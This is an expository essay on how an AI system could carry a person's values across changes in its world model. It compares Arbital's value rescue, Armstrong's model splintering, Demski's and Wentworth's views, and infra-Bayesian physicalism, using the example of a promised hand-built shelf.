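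Pärnpuu argues that the problem is several problems, some harder than others. A new model can be more or less detailed than the old one, or it can have the same level of detail but a different context, as when a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. A goal can also turn out to refer to something that doesn't exist, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. The corridor and the half-built shelf both involve a change in detail, but the answer is obvious only for the corridor, so one method may not be enough even for a single kind of change.

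### Reconstructing the concept from what made it matter

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, if something you value, $X$, turns out to consist of $Y$, then $Y$ takes over the role of $X$ in your utility function. In the article's example, people who value warmth in the world for its own sake learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that heat does not exist and despair, or they could conclude that particles in disordered motion are what they valued all along and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters.

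The article presents this as a claim about how people should respond, while acknowledging that logic doesn't require it. Someone who has stopped caring about warmth is consistent, and so is someone who cares about the motion of particles. A confused person who wants only to become consistent could end up as either. The article therefore appeals to her intuitions and suggests asking what she would have valued if she had grown up knowing the truth.

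The rule needs more work if $X$ turns out to be two things. If people had valued the heat of a fire and the heat of chili peppers as one kind of warmth, they could go on valuing both or change their minds about one of them. Similarly, in the case of the half-built shelf, "built by her" used to cover her decisions, her movements and the time she spent. We can decide which of these the value carries over to by asking why the concept mattered to her. An evening of shared work can fulfil most of the promise if she wanted her daughter to have something her mother had worked on, but not if she wanted to show that she could manage without the machine.

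Some values rest on a false theory. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had come to value the fluid. When they learn that it doesn't exist, they can go back to their original feelings about warmth and connect those with the motion of particles, rather than look for the fluid's closest substitute, which might be electricity. Similarly, the woman may believe that a shelf counts as hand-built only if no machine has touched the wood, and then learn that a sawmill cut the planks. Taken literally, her theory now implies that she has broken every such promise she ever made. She would do better to drop the theory and return to her reasons for making the promises.

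The main objection is that this gives the translator a great deal of discretion. Arbital leaves open which of a person's explicit moral theories to preserve. The translator could keep every theory that doesn't need much stretching, distrust those that rest on fragile reasoning, or start again from intuitions alone. Starting again could lose principles people reached through mistakes, such as rights they first justified by believing that God created all souls equal. Keeping everything could preserve incoherent or cruel theories. The article considers each of these rules internally consistent, so the translator can't use consistency to choose among them either.

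### Asking when old features come apart

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed building a utility function from partial preferences, thinks that AI systems should concentrate on the step from one imperfect model to the next, without trying to approximate a perfect one. He describes a model by its features, the situations it covers and the probabilities it gives. A refined model covers everything the old one did, and a map $q$ sends each familiar situation $e^*$ in the new model to its counterpart in the old one. A reward $R^*$ on the new features is a refactoring of the old reward $R$ if

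$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*))$$

in all familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones, $R^*$ can take any value. Armstrong calls it splintering when several natural refactorings of the same reward disagree in situations that the new model allows.

In the shelf example, we could replace "built by her" with her share of the decisions or with her share of the movements. After a promise, these give:

| Who decides | Who does the work | Utility by share of decisions | Utility by share of movements |
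|---|---|---|---|
| She | She | 10 | 10 |
| The machine | The machine | 0 | 0 |
| She | The machine | 10 | 0 |
| The machine | She | 0 | 10 |

The first two rows cover every evening in the old model, so no amount of old data can show which replacement is right. The replacements disagree completely if she directs the machine or follows its instructions step by step.

Armstrong proposes that when a machine's reward splinters, it should become more cautious or ask a person for guidance. This resembles the worst-case planning in *Inverse Reward Design*, but there the robot lacked evidence about the weight for lava, whereas here the feature itself has become ambiguous. After a promise, the worst case in both mixed rows is 0, so a cautious machine asks her or leaves the whole job to her. Without a promise, it can build the shelf for a guaranteed 8 and doesn't have to find out what counts as hers.

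The word "natural" is the weak point. Suppose a rule counts her share of the decisions, except on evenings when the work is split, which it gives an arbitrary value. That rule also fits all the old evenings. If such rules were allowed, every change of model that added new situations would splinter the reward, and the machine would never stop asking. Armstrong excludes them by requiring simplicity, but doesn't settle how to measure it. The measure could also miss a case that matters. One reader of his proposal expects such warning signs to prevent many failures, but not to catch every bad situation in advance.

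Asking the woman can fill in details she left out when describing a preference. But if she has never thought about building a shelf together with a machine, the question may create her preference, as Russell's films might.

### Letting the person's preferences govern the translation

Demski thinks designers shouldn't impose a method of translation, because how to handle such a case depends on the person's preferences. People have often valued things that turned out not to exist, and they have views about better and worse ways to respond. He wants a machine to learn the responses that people endorse on reflection, which may differ from what they do.

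The woman might have a clear preference of this kind. She made the promise to her daughter, so she may think her daughter should decide whether a shelf built with the machine's help counts. The machine could then ask the daughter. It would not have arrived at this from the structure of the two models or from a general preference for simple functions.

Demski extends the point to beliefs. If a machine believed that the moon was made of blue cheese and acted on that belief, a person might object to its plans even if it had her utility function exactly right. He therefore proposes that the machine use models that meet her standards. If she trusts machine learning more than her own guesses, those standards already allow the machine to rely on what it has learned.

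Wentworth agrees that the person's preferences matter when a translation fails, but disagrees about how often they are needed. He expects that a general method can find the correspondences between two models and report an error where a correspondence is missing. If he is right, the person's preferences are needed only in those cases. Demski doubts that such a method exists and thinks we may not need one.

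Preferences about translation are also expressed in someone's concepts. If the woman says that her daughter should decide, a later model may raise questions about what counts as the daughter's own decision, for example if the machine has influenced her. There may be preferences about how to answer those questions too, but eventually some question will be left that no preference settles. Arbital acknowledges a similar loop in its own proposal, which claims that we should rescue our values even though the concept of "should" may itself need rescuing. The article accepts the loop in the hope that people will still endorse the rescued concept afterwards. Someone who had answered the first question differently might be just as satisfied with another concept.

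### Value over computations

One way to avoid repeated translation is to choose a domain that every future model can describe. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses computations, so an agent's loss (the opposite of utility) depends on which computations the universe runs and what their results are. Hypotheses about physics can differ in what they contain, and a mathematical procedure determines which computations are running under each one. Kosoy says the theory deals with ontology identification by asserting that an ontology of computations is the correct one and providing ways to translate others into it.

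Such a domain can include who built the shelf even if nobody ever finds out, because measuring and drilling require different computations in the woman's brain than spending the evening on the sofa does.

In the original theory, running more computations could never make things worse. The destruction of the universe was therefore always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world full of suffering could never be bad overall. Most people disagree, and when a reader asked how the theory could then represent humans, Kosoy said she didn't know but offered some possibilities. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by changing the procedure that determines which computations are running. This is a mathematical construction and doesn't show that human values can be written in this form.

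To apply this to the shelf, someone would still have to specify which computations count as keeping a promise. On the evening they work together, the universe runs both the woman's decisions and the machine's, and we couldn't tell from a complete list of both whether she built the shelf. The theory also treats a computation the same way whether it runs in a brain or a computer, except for its effects on which other computations run. If the value of a kept promise attached only to the computation of her building the shelf, a sufficiently detailed simulation of her building it would be worth just as much, even though her daughter would still have no shelf.
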